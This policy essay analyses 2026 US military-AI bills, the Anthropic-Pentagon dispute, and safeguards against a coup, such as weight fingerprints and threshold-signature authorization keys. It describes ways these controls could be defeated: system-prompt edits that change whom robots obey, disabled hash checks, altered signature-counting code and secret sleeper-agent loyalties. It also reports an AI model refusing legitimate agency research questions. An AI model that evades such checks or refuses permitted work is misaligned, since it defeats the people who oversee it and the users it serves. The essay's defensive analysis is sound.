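Under the bill, a robot loses this exemption if it has any mode in which it is meant to select its own targets. A software update that added such a mode would need a vote in Congress, however little it cost, unless another exemption applied. Low-cost updates of this kind can escape review by Germany's budget committee.

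Gillibrand relies on internal approval for other risky uses of AI, including support for lethal targeting and cyber operations that affect outside networks. One official, at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to approve each application in writing. The department would notify Congress 15 days before first deploying a new category of application, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

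In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, the anthropologist Roberto González asked what good such a law would do if an under secretary could approve AI for lethal targeting or nuclear command. His objection seems right for targeting, but another section of the bill bans AI from selecting targets for nuclear weapons or launching them, even with approval. González also asked what penalties officials would face. The bill sets none for fielding a weapon without approval, whereas O'Keefe's scheme would make officials and suppliers liable for wilful violations.

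No other lawmaker had joined the bill when Gillibrand announced it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

### Keeping a human in control

The *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, the only stand-alone bill with a Republican sponsor, requires much less. Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs introduced it with Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican. The bill's official record also lists a fourth sponsor, Valerie Foushee.

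The bipartisan bill introduced by Barrett, Beyer and Jacobs would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever the armed forces use an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon with the intention to kill. Because of the word "or", someone could meet this requirement by supervising the weapon without approving each strike. Barrett's office promises "meaningful" oversight in *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (2026), but that word does not appear in the bill's requirement.

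For the first five years, operators would also have to check each target against a source that doesn't rely entirely on AI. This could prevent some mistakes, such as a strike on a school that software has labelled a barracks. It would do little to stop someone planning a coup, because they could confirm the location of a parliament on a map.

The Pentagon would have to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping each use of force, which could help prosecutors afterwards. Missile defences and similar systems would be exempt, but nobody could waive the rule for other weapons. Congress would not have to approve anything, but it would receive one report, within a year, on how far the rule had prevented or delayed the use of force.

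Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or to track people in the United States without an individual legal basis. The Pentagon also could not use autonomous weapons to kill "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The bill doesn't define "appropriate", so the Pentagon would largely decide what qualifies. AIP's page on the bill listed no co-sponsors in June.

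Slotkin's bill would require other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow Directive 3000.09 as it stood on 25 January 2023, so the president's revision of the directive would not loosen the rules for those uses. The House bill instead refers to the directive "or any successor regulation", so any replacement the Pentagon writes would apply.

### Slotkin's waiver

The secretary of defence could waive Slotkin's rule on autonomous weapons for a particular system, but not her rules on nuclear weapons or surveillance. The waiver lasts up to a year, and the secretary can renew it for up to another year. The bill doesn't say whether the secretary can renew it more than once, but the secretary's lawyers would probably argue that he can renew it every year indefinitely.

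The secretary must make the waiver decision personally and certify to the congressional defence committees that extraordinary circumstances affect national security and that the weapon is no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result "inconsistent with commander intent". Congress must receive notice of the waiver within five days after the secretary issues it.

The comparison with human operators is a sensible test for accidents, but not for the risk of a coup. A robot would score perfectly if it carried out every order from a general plotting a coup, and would fail if it refused his illegal orders.

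Even for accidents, the bill doesn't specify how certain the test results must be. Suppose human operators make a mistake in 1% of engagements and the robot in 2%. The robot would have about a 36% chance of getting through 50 test engagements without a mistake, and could then look better than the humans.

A coup could also be over within five days. Martial law in South Korea lasted about six hours in 2024. Even if Congress learned of a dangerous waiver in time, it would normally need a veto-proof majority to cancel the waiver. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Responsible Statecraft that Congress should have to vote to approve such weapons instead.

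### More signatures inside the Pentagon

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act) would write a version of the Pentagon's two-stage review into law. The same senior officials would approve each weapon, without a vote by Congress. The Pentagon's directive allows waivers of the reviews, but the bill's section on reviews does not.

Like Gillibrand, Schiff exempts from the senior review weapons whose operators select the targets. He also exempts supervised systems that defend bases, unless their fire could reach densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. That exception would bring some systems in a capital city under review, but not the patrol robots with human operators.

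The HALO Act puts one person in charge of each weapon's use of force. This "designated commander," the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, must exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control." The system must also have limits on where and when it operates, which it can't widen without explicit human authorization. These limits resemble the territorial lock discussed earlier, except that the officer who wants to move the robots could lift them.

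Another clause requires a weapon to get the commander's review before "taking actions contravening applicable law". Taken literally, this means that a robot that recognized an order as illegal would have to ask the commander about it, even if he had given the order. A law-following system would refuse instead. The HALO Act separately bans uses of AI that violate the Constitution or federal law, so Schiff probably did not mean to let commanders approve crimes. But the clause would be safer if it required the robot to stop.

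Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would bar the Pentagon from fielding a weapon that attacks without human supervision until the department's director of operational test and evaluation had certified it. The director's office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Before certification, a separate team would have to try to jam, deceive or manipulate the weapon. The bill would also require new tests after significant software updates, which could catch a fault or a secret loyalty that an update had introduced.

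The director's job is testing, so he may be less eager to approve a weapon than the officials who want to buy it. But he works in the Defense Department, and the president can dismiss him. Kelly's bill has no waiver. It would give Congress regular reports and classified briefings but would not require its consent.

Some safeguards in Kelly's bill are also weaker than they sound. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon and stop its use of force "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that the requirement to be able to stop the use of force does not apply to a weapon designed without a way to do so. The bill protects operators from reprisal for reporting unreliable weapons, but not for reporting unlawful orders.

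### What the Senate committee adopted

Many of these ideas reached the defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft 18 to 9 in June, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

The AI rules mostly follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and include large parts of Kelly's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules into the base text, the draft to which members offer amendments. Slotkin, whose bill partly overlaps with the rules, told NOTUS that this was "a real sign" of agreement between the parties (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*).

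The draft requires human judgment and "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Operators must be able to supervise weapons and step in, and the weapons must record how they select targets. The Pentagon would have to record failures and near misses in a central repository. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft also bans using the technology to monitor or profile people in the United States. But the Arms Control Association found the draft's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills.

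The committee would also write the review process from the 2023 directive into law. This is an improvement because a president can order changes to a directive, as Trump had done days earlier, but can't repeal a law alone. However, the reviewers would still answer to the president. The draft also gives a large role to the director of operational test and evaluation, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut his office's funding by two-thirds, and the office might then struggle to test the weapons properly.

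Gillibrand had planned to offer parts of her bill as amendments. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's draft would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but leaves out her proposed ban on AI choosing nuclear targets. The association's account doesn't mention a congressional vote on individual weapons.

MeriTalk reports that the same draft authorizes a new combatant command for autonomous systems. Congress might therefore put much of the robot force under one commander and leave approval of the robots to the Pentagon. That would go against Forethought's advice to divide control of military AI, unless the law also limited how many robots the commander could use.

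### What happened in the House

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the defence bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. That version would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models faster, neither of which would require another institution's approval.

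Barrett then submitted an amendment for the full House to consider. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would prohibit autonomous weapons from using "offensive lethal force" without appropriate human judgment, but the secretary of defence could waive the prohibition. The stand-alone bill he introduced a month later dropped the waiver.

The full House passed the defence bill on 22 July with the incident-reporting programme still in it. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports a vote of 219 to 206, largely along party lines, but Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reports 216 to 212.

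### What might survive

The Senate never debated its committee's draft on the floor because a motion to begin debate failed on 14 July, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed. Democrats objected to the level of defence spending and to the president's military action against Iran, not to the AI rules.

Staff nevertheless began to reconcile the two versions in September. The leaders of the two armed services committees planned their first negotiating meeting for late November, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The firm thought a vote in either chamber was unlikely before December. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily, so an unrelated budget dispute could delay the AI rules further.

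In mid-November, none of these rules was law. Holland & Knight thought Congress would probably still pass a defence bill, and did not list AI among the main disputes. That is mildly encouraging for the Senate's rules, but negotiators can drop a provision without much dispute. The leading Democrat on the House committee was unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise.

The stand-alone bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and nearly all the sponsors are Democrats, so new versions may be received more favourably. But Gillibrand's ban would have to become law before Congress could use it to block a weapon. Trump could veto it, though he might accept it as part of a defence bill he wanted to sign.

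### The Pentagon's response

The Pentagon does not seem to have responded publicly to the individual bills. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the Pentagon would probably have little trouble accepting a law that used the same words, but a vote on each weapon would be a much larger change.

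The administration's other actions suggest that it would resist such a vote. The week Responsible Statecraft published its article on the Gillibrand and Slotkin bills, Trump signed an executive order that called for AI to be "deployed rapidly to confront any and all threats" and rejected "overly burdensome regulation".

The Pentagon had already cut off Anthropic after the company refused to let its AI be used for fully autonomous targeting or for spying on Americans. The Pentagon told suppliers that it must be able to use their AI for "all lawful purposes". This position strengthens the case for legislation, because if the Pentagon accepts only limits that are in the law, anyone who wants to limit its use of AI has to get Congress to enact them.

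### How the measures compare

The comparison below covers six measures, counting the Senate committee's draft. Only one requires multi-institution approval, and only for autonomous weapons that it doesn't exempt.

| Type of rule | Measure | Whose consent is needed | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | No official or outside body; a human must oversee lethal use | Receives one report |
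| Human control | Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | No official or outside body, but the secretary of defence can waive the human-judgment rule | Hears of waivers within five days |
| Internal approval | Kelly's bill | The Pentagon's testing director | Receives reports and briefings |
| Internal approval | Schiff's HALO Act | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | No vote on weapons |
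| Internal approval, with human-control rules | Senate committee's draft | The Pentagon officials who conduct the existing review | No vote on individual weapons reported |
| Internal approval | Gillibrand's bill, for other high-risk AI | One senior Pentagon official | Usually hears 15 days before deployment |
| Multi-institution approval | Gillibrand's bill, for autonomous weapons that are not exempt | The House, the Senate and the president, unless Congress overrides a veto | Must pass a law before fielding |

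## Who should approve changes to a military AI's rules and values?

When a parliament approves an armed robot, it approves one version of the software. The army can later retrain the robot's AI, rewrite its instructions or load a new target list, and the robot may then obey someone else. Changes to whom a military AI obeys, or to which orders it refuses, should therefore need outside approval, as the original system did. Most other changes shouldn't need it, or the army couldn't keep its software up to date. In the United States, AI companies and the Defense Department currently share control over such changes. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the department over who sets the rules reached two federal courts.

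### What can change while the hardware stays the same

A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Retraining produces new weights, and fine-tuning adjusts the existing ones with some extra training. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each task, and changing it takes no training. Someone could add "Treat any order from the president's office as lawful" in a minute, and a robot that used to refuse the president's illegal orders might start to carry them out.

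| Layer | What a change could do | Who usually controls it today |
|---|---|---|
| Model specification | Redefine which orders the AI should refuse | The company that trains the model |
| Weights | Add a new loyalty or remove a refusal | The company, or anyone with a copy if the weights are public |
| System prompt | Tell the AI whose orders count | The contractor or military unit that builds the application |
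| Filters and routing software | Block a request or send it to another model | The supplier, a contractor or the armed forces |
| Target lists, maps and lists of authorized users | Change whom the system attacks, where it operates and who commands it | The armed forces |
| Terms of use | Permit a new kind of mission | The supplier and the government, by contract |

The Anthropic case produced unusually detailed evidence about some of these layers. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the Pentagon receives Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national security users. Anthropic trains each version. Cloud companies and the department then test it without Anthropic's supervision before the department approves it for operations. Once approved, the model stays the same until a new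 version replaces it, and Anthropic can't alter it, switch it off or read what users ask it.

Under this arrangement, one party had to train new weights and another had to accept them. Nobody seems to have designed this as protection against a coup, but a president would probably have needed Anthropic's help to train Claude to be loyal to him. He would not have needed Anthropic's help to change the instructions and target lists used with the model.

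The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* recommends a state-owned software layer that decides which model handles each task and what happens if one is unavailable. But whoever ran that layer could keep the approved model and send the orders it refuses to a more obedient one.

### Fingerprints of the approved version

A *hash* is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters however large the file is. A hash can identify an exact version of the weights, because changing a single number in them produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one.

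For the 600 patrol robots from the earlier example, the check could work like this:

1. Independent testers examine a version of the AI, and parliament approves it.
2. Parliament's technical office, a court and the defence ministry each calculate the hash from the tested file and keep their own record.
3. Each robot recalculates the hash when it starts and stays off if the result doesn't match. A robot with a 20-gigabyte model that can process one gigabyte a second would need 20 seconds.
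4. Inspectors from any of the three bodies check robots chosen at random, in case someone has disabled the automatic check.

Several bodies need to each keep a copy of the record, because a ministry with the only copy could replace both the weights and the reference hash. Random inspections are also fairly effective. If someone had secretly altered 30 of the 600 robots, inspecting 50 at random would find at least one altered robot about 93% of the time.

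A matching hash proves only that the file is the one people approved. If that file already contained a secret loyalty, every robot running it would still pass the check. Forethought points out that researchers have built AI "sleeper agents" that hide their real goals until they can act on them, so the worry is more than theoretical.

A fingerprint of the weights also does not detect changes to the system prompt, the routing software or the list of people who may give orders, so these need their own fingerprints. Target lists may change several times a day in a war, so it would make more sense to set fixed limits on them, such as "military vehicles within 20 kilometres of the border", than to fingerprint every version.

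### Separate people for separate jobs

Banks often require one employee to enter a large payment and another to release it. The same principle, *separation of duties*, would stop the engineer who writes a change to a military AI from also testing and installing it, so a lone saboteur would need accomplices. But a president might still be able to force a change through if the engineer, the tester and the installer all worked for his defence minister. At least one of the three would have to work for someone who doesn't answer to the president.

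Several parties should also review changes to the model specification, because one clause can alter whom the system obeys. Suppose the approved text requires robots to refuse illegal orders "whoever gives them", and a revision adds "unless the attorney general has certified the order as lawful". A legislator with no technical training could compare the two texts and see the problem. A military lawyer might notice subtler changes, such as a new definition of "emergency".

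Even if the written rules and values are sound, the company could train the model on examples that contradict them. Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. It also recommends security strong enough to stop a company's own senior executives from tampering with models, and AI research systems that refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Such refusals matter more as AI does more of the work of training its successors, because fewer employees will be able to notice the tampering.

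### When a change needs new approval

Under O'Keefe's scheme, the list of modifications that Congress attaches to an approval could allow maintenance, interface improvements and security upgrades, but forbid adapting the system to new and riskier uses.

Lists like these will leave many changes in between. For those, a rule based on a change's effects would work better than one requiring re-approval after any "major" change. A change would need outside approval if it affected who may give orders, which orders the system refuses, where and against whom it may use force, or how others can inspect and stop it. The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Retraining a robot's vision system might alter a billion numbers without affecting whom it obeys, while one new line in a system prompt could give one person control of the whole force. A waiver for a particular system, like the one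 in Slotkin's bill, also raises the question of which changes need re-approval once the army modifies that system.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the approved version refuses 99% of the unlawful orders in a test, and the ministry may install any update that lowers this figure by no more than one percentage point. After ten such updates, the robots might refuse only 89%. If testers compared each update with the version parliament approved, instead of with the previous update, a second one-point drop would require a new vote.

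### Five updates to the patrol robots

| Update | What it affects | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| A patch for a security flaw in the radio software | Protection against hackers | None, but the ministry reports it |
| A retrained vision model that recognizes people in snow | How well the robots see | Internal |
| A new type of enemy vehicle on the target list | What the robots may attack near the border | Internal |
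| A system prompt that makes the president's legal opinions binding | Which orders the robots refuse | Outside |
| Permission for the president's office to command robots directly | Whom the robots obey | Outside |

A patch needs no approval if testers can quickly confirm that it leaves the fingerprints of the weights, instructions and command permissions unchanged. But a patch to the software that checks the fingerprints should need outside approval, because it could disable every other safeguard.

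The ministry can approve the vision update and the new target on its own only under certain conditions. Retraining can have unexpected side effects, so testers should repeat the unlawful-order tests before the army installs the new vision model. If the robots refused fewer of those orders than before, the update would need outside approval. Adding "people blocking a public building" to the target list, rather than a vehicle, would require a vote.

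Someone also has to decide which category each change belongs in. If the ministry sorted its own updates, it could avoid stricter approval by calling the new system prompt a clarification. Parliament's technical office could instead see every change before installation and move it to a stricter category if needed. The robots would run the old version until the office decided. This would cause some delay, and an army can't wait long if its enemy finds new ways to jam its robots every day. That's one reason to keep the "no approval" category fairly wide for communications and security, and to let commanders go back to an earlier approved version at any time without asking.

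### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed about the terms of use, the last layer in the first table. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance while both restrictions were in force.

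In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law wasn't written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

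The two men met on 24 February. According to an undisputed account in Judge Lin's order, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop its restrictions on Claude. If it still refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without them. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

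Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations and barred all military contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating.

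Anthropic probably never asked for a veto over operations. The best evidence that it did is Michael's statement that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to phone the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other part in operational decisions. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

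### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Lin blocked the one before her on 26 March, but in April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other. Its judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against the courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

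In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied the company a chance to respond first. She also held that the designation didn't fit the law Hegseth had used, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

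On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law covering "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that building restrictions into Claude through training counted as manipulation, even though Anthropic's motives were good (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The judges thought the company's control over new versions was enough, writing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

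The courts also drew different lessons from Claude's past refusals. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the D.C. Circuit gave weight to Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and to the department's fear that people could die if Claude refused during an operation. Lin discussed what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The refusals therefore seem weak evidence about Claude Gov, although a refusal in combat would be more serious than one in a laboratory.

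Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

Her warning matters for coup prevention too. A company that trains robots to refuse illegal orders is also building restrictions into them. If the department's lawyers considered a refused order legal, the majority's reasoning might let the department designate that company as well. According to National Law Review, the ruling could even reach a software firm that can cut off customers who don't pay. Suppliers would probably be safer if Congress required the refusals, since the department could then hardly call them a company's private preference.

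### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The legal writer Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could agree to rehear the case and still uphold the ruling.

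As of 20 November the designation was still in force. It bars Claude from Defense Department work, including work by contractors, but not from work for the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael told CNBC that day that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, in an interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two Lin described, and Michael may have been referring to earlier terms.

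A complete victory would protect Anthropic from punishment for refusing the terms, but it would not give the company a veto. Lin herself wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, so it could buy a different model.

### Should a supplier be able to say no?

One argument for giving the supplier a veto is that the president can't dismiss its engineers. Another is that the company knows its model best. Amodei told the department that his proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing military expertise. Congress also hasn't yet passed rules on most of these uses, so a contract may be the only limit on them. Forethought adds that a leader might ignore a written promise, but can't remove technically enforced terms of service on his own.

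Lin found that Anthropic's two restrictions were purely contractual, with no technical enforcement, and that the company couldn't see whether the department obeyed them. Claude might still have refused some forbidden tasks because of its training.

One objection to supplier control is that voters didn't choose Anthropic's executives. Hegseth raised it in February, and it has force even for people who dislike how he treated the company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations when it keeps control over lawful uses. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* adds that a supplier can gain leverage over the armed forces, even without bad intentions, by changing its policies, updating its model or threatening to withdraw.

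Another objection is that a chief executive who alone decided what went into a military model would be as dangerous as a president with the same power. In its work on coups, Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely people to create secret loyalties in AI systems.

The government can also easily get around one company's veto when there are several suppliers, because it needs only one to accept. If each of five companies independently had a 70% chance of refusing a dangerous contract term, the chance that all five would refuse is only 17%. The punishment of Anthropic has probably made the other companies less likely to refuse.

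The objections are strongest against a supplier that can intervene during an operation. A phone call to a company in the middle of a battle is a bad way to decide whether a weapon may fire, and the department was right to resist any such arrangement. Limits that a company states openly before the sale are much easier to defend, because the department can plan around them or buy something else. For changes to a model's weights, it is probably safest if the supplier trains the model, the armed forces test it, and a legislature must approve any change in whom it obeys, so that neither the company nor the president can make that change alone.

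### The terms other companies accepted

Since Hegseth's January order, the Pentagon has expected companies that want to sell it AI services to accept "any lawful use". He told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department on the day Anthropic lost its place.

OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which generally means software that checks requests or answers and can block some of them. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called it "safety theater". He was writing about a rival within hours of losing the government's business, so his description deserves some caution. Whether such a layer restrains anyone depends on who can change it. If OpenAI ran it and the department couldn't switch it off, it could be a stronger limit than Anthropic's contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. If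 the department could change the layer on its own, the layer would protect against mistakes by ordinary users but not against the department's leaders.

| | Anthropic's terms | "Any lawful use" | "Any lawful use" with a safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful uses the supplier forbids | Two | None | None by contract, though the software may block some |
| Who first judges whether a use is lawful | The department | The department | The department |
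| What could stop a forbidden use | A contract dispute, or a refusal the model learned in training | A court, or a refusal the model learned in training | The same, plus the software if nobody disables it |

O'Keefe asks what an "any lawful use" clause allows and who decides. The department's own lawyers would decide first, so a supplier would have little ground to object under the clause if those lawyers called a doubtful order legal.

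Anthropic's terms might not have done better in a coup. If human operators directed the 600 patrol robots to surround parliament, the operation would involve neither autonomous killing nor mass surveillance. A contract meant to prevent this would need another restriction, such as a ban on using the AI to control armed robots in the capital without parliament's consent.

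## How would authorization keys held by separate institutions work?

Authorization keys would build an approval requirement into the machines. Each robot would reject any order that lacked a valid digital signature, and several institutions would have to cooperate to produce one. If only a contract forbade an army to send robots into the capital without parliament's consent, the robots would still be able to go.

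In *k-of-n authorization*, *n* institutions hold keys and an order is valid only if at least *k* of them approve it. Under a two-of-three rule, any two holders can approve an order, and any two can block it by refusing. In general, blocking an order takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals.

Most of the necessary cryptography already exists. The harder problems are keeping the army from removing the authorization check and finding key-holders who are independent of one another.

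### Splitting a key

A digital signature depends on a pair of numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature from the text of an order. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't produce one. If someone changes a single character of the order, the signature no longer matches.

Anyone who steals the private key, or threatens its owner, can sign anything. *Frictionless Authentication System* (2018), a paper about logging in with several personal devices, describes a key stored on one device as a single point of failure. It proposes giving each device only a share of the key.

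A small example shows how this works. Suppose the private key is 7, and any two of three institutions should be able to use it. Someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Parliament receives the height of the line at *x* = 1, which is 10. A court receives the height at *x* = 2, which is 13, and an independent commission receives the height at *x* = 3, which is 16. Two points determine a straight line, so any two institutions can work back to 7. One point fits a line from any starting height, so one institution alone learns nothing about the key. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of clock arithmetic to make this strictly true.)

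For a higher threshold, a curve replaces the line:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*ᵏ⁻¹

Here *s* is the private key and the other coefficients are random. It takes *k* points to determine the curve.

The institutions shouldn't reassemble the key, because the computer that did so could keep a copy. A *threshold signature* lets them sign an order without reassembling it. Suppose the order is the number 5, the key is 7, and signing means multiplying the two, so the correct signature is 35. Parliament multiplies the order by its share of the key, 10, to get 50, and the court multiplies it by its share, 13, to get 65. Anyone can then get the signature by calculating 2 × 50 − 65 = 35, without using the key itself. In this toy version an outsider could divide 35 by 5 to discover the key, so real schemes use operations that nobody knows a practical way to reverse.

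Whoever split the key into shares would still know the whole key. *Building Blocks of Sharding Blockchain Systems* (2021) describes distributed key generation, which avoids this by having the holders create their shares together. The defence ministry would then never have to possess the complete key, even during setup.

### A robot that rejects unsigned orders

For the 600 patrol robots, a two-of-three scheme could work like this:

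1. The president's office writes an order that names the robots, the area, the mission, the start and expiry times, and a serial number.
2. Parliament, the court and the commission each read it. Those that agree calculate their parts of the signature on their own computers.
3. A relay combines two parts into one signature and sends it to the robots with the order. The relay holds no secrets, so whoever runs it could delay an order but couldn't forge one.
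4. A chip in each robot checks the signature against the public key. It also checks the time and serial number, in case someone is replaying an old order.
5. If any check fails, the chip cuts power to the motors and weapons.

The robots wouldn't need powerful computers for this. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) reports that such signatures are practical on limited hardware, and gives drone fleets as a possible use. Its method remains secure however much computing power an attacker has. It seems best suited to fleets whose size the owner fixes in advance.

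Another 2026 paper, *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested k-of-n approval for decisions about AI agents, with three imaginary key-holders called Alice, Bob and Carol. The software rejected decisions with too few signatures and caught an attempt to count Alice's key twice. When an attacker combined Alice's genuine signature with a forged one for Bob, it rejected the result in all 1,000 trials. Its error messages distinguished a missing signature from a false one, so an operator could tell a slow approver from an attack. The tests don't show what Alice and Bob would do if soldiers came to their offices, and the software would accept two genuine signatures given under threat.

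A simpler robot could store three separate public keys and count ordinary signatures. This would record who approved each order, which a threshold signature need not do. But the protection would depend on the counting code, and a plotter who changed "2" to "1" there would need only one approval. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) proposes a combination in which approvers sign with ordinary keys and also contribute secret shares that together produce a seal. A thief with enough signing keys but no shares can't make the seal. The holders can periodically refresh their shares, which makes old stolen ones useless. For military orders, the combination looks better than either method alone, because investigators would want to know who had approved an unlawful order.

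A simpler design keeps the whole key in a secure device that signs an order after receiving enough approvals. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) describes this as a practical interim step, but notes that anyone who gets the device to use its key without permission bypasses all the approvers. If the defence ministry housed the device, the keys held by parliament and the court would add little protection against the ministry.

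### What nuclear locks can teach

Nuclear weapons already have locks of this general kind. A *permissive action link* is a device in or on a weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. The earliest were little more than ordinary locks. Some later ones encrypt the weapon's firing data, so it can't detonate properly without the code. Tampering can also make the weapon destroy itself without a nuclear explosion.

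The *two-person rule* requires two authorized people for any access or action. In a US Minuteman missile crew, both officers must compare the code in a launch order with one in a sealed envelope and agree that the order is genuine. The envelope is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of the locks. They then turn two launch keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

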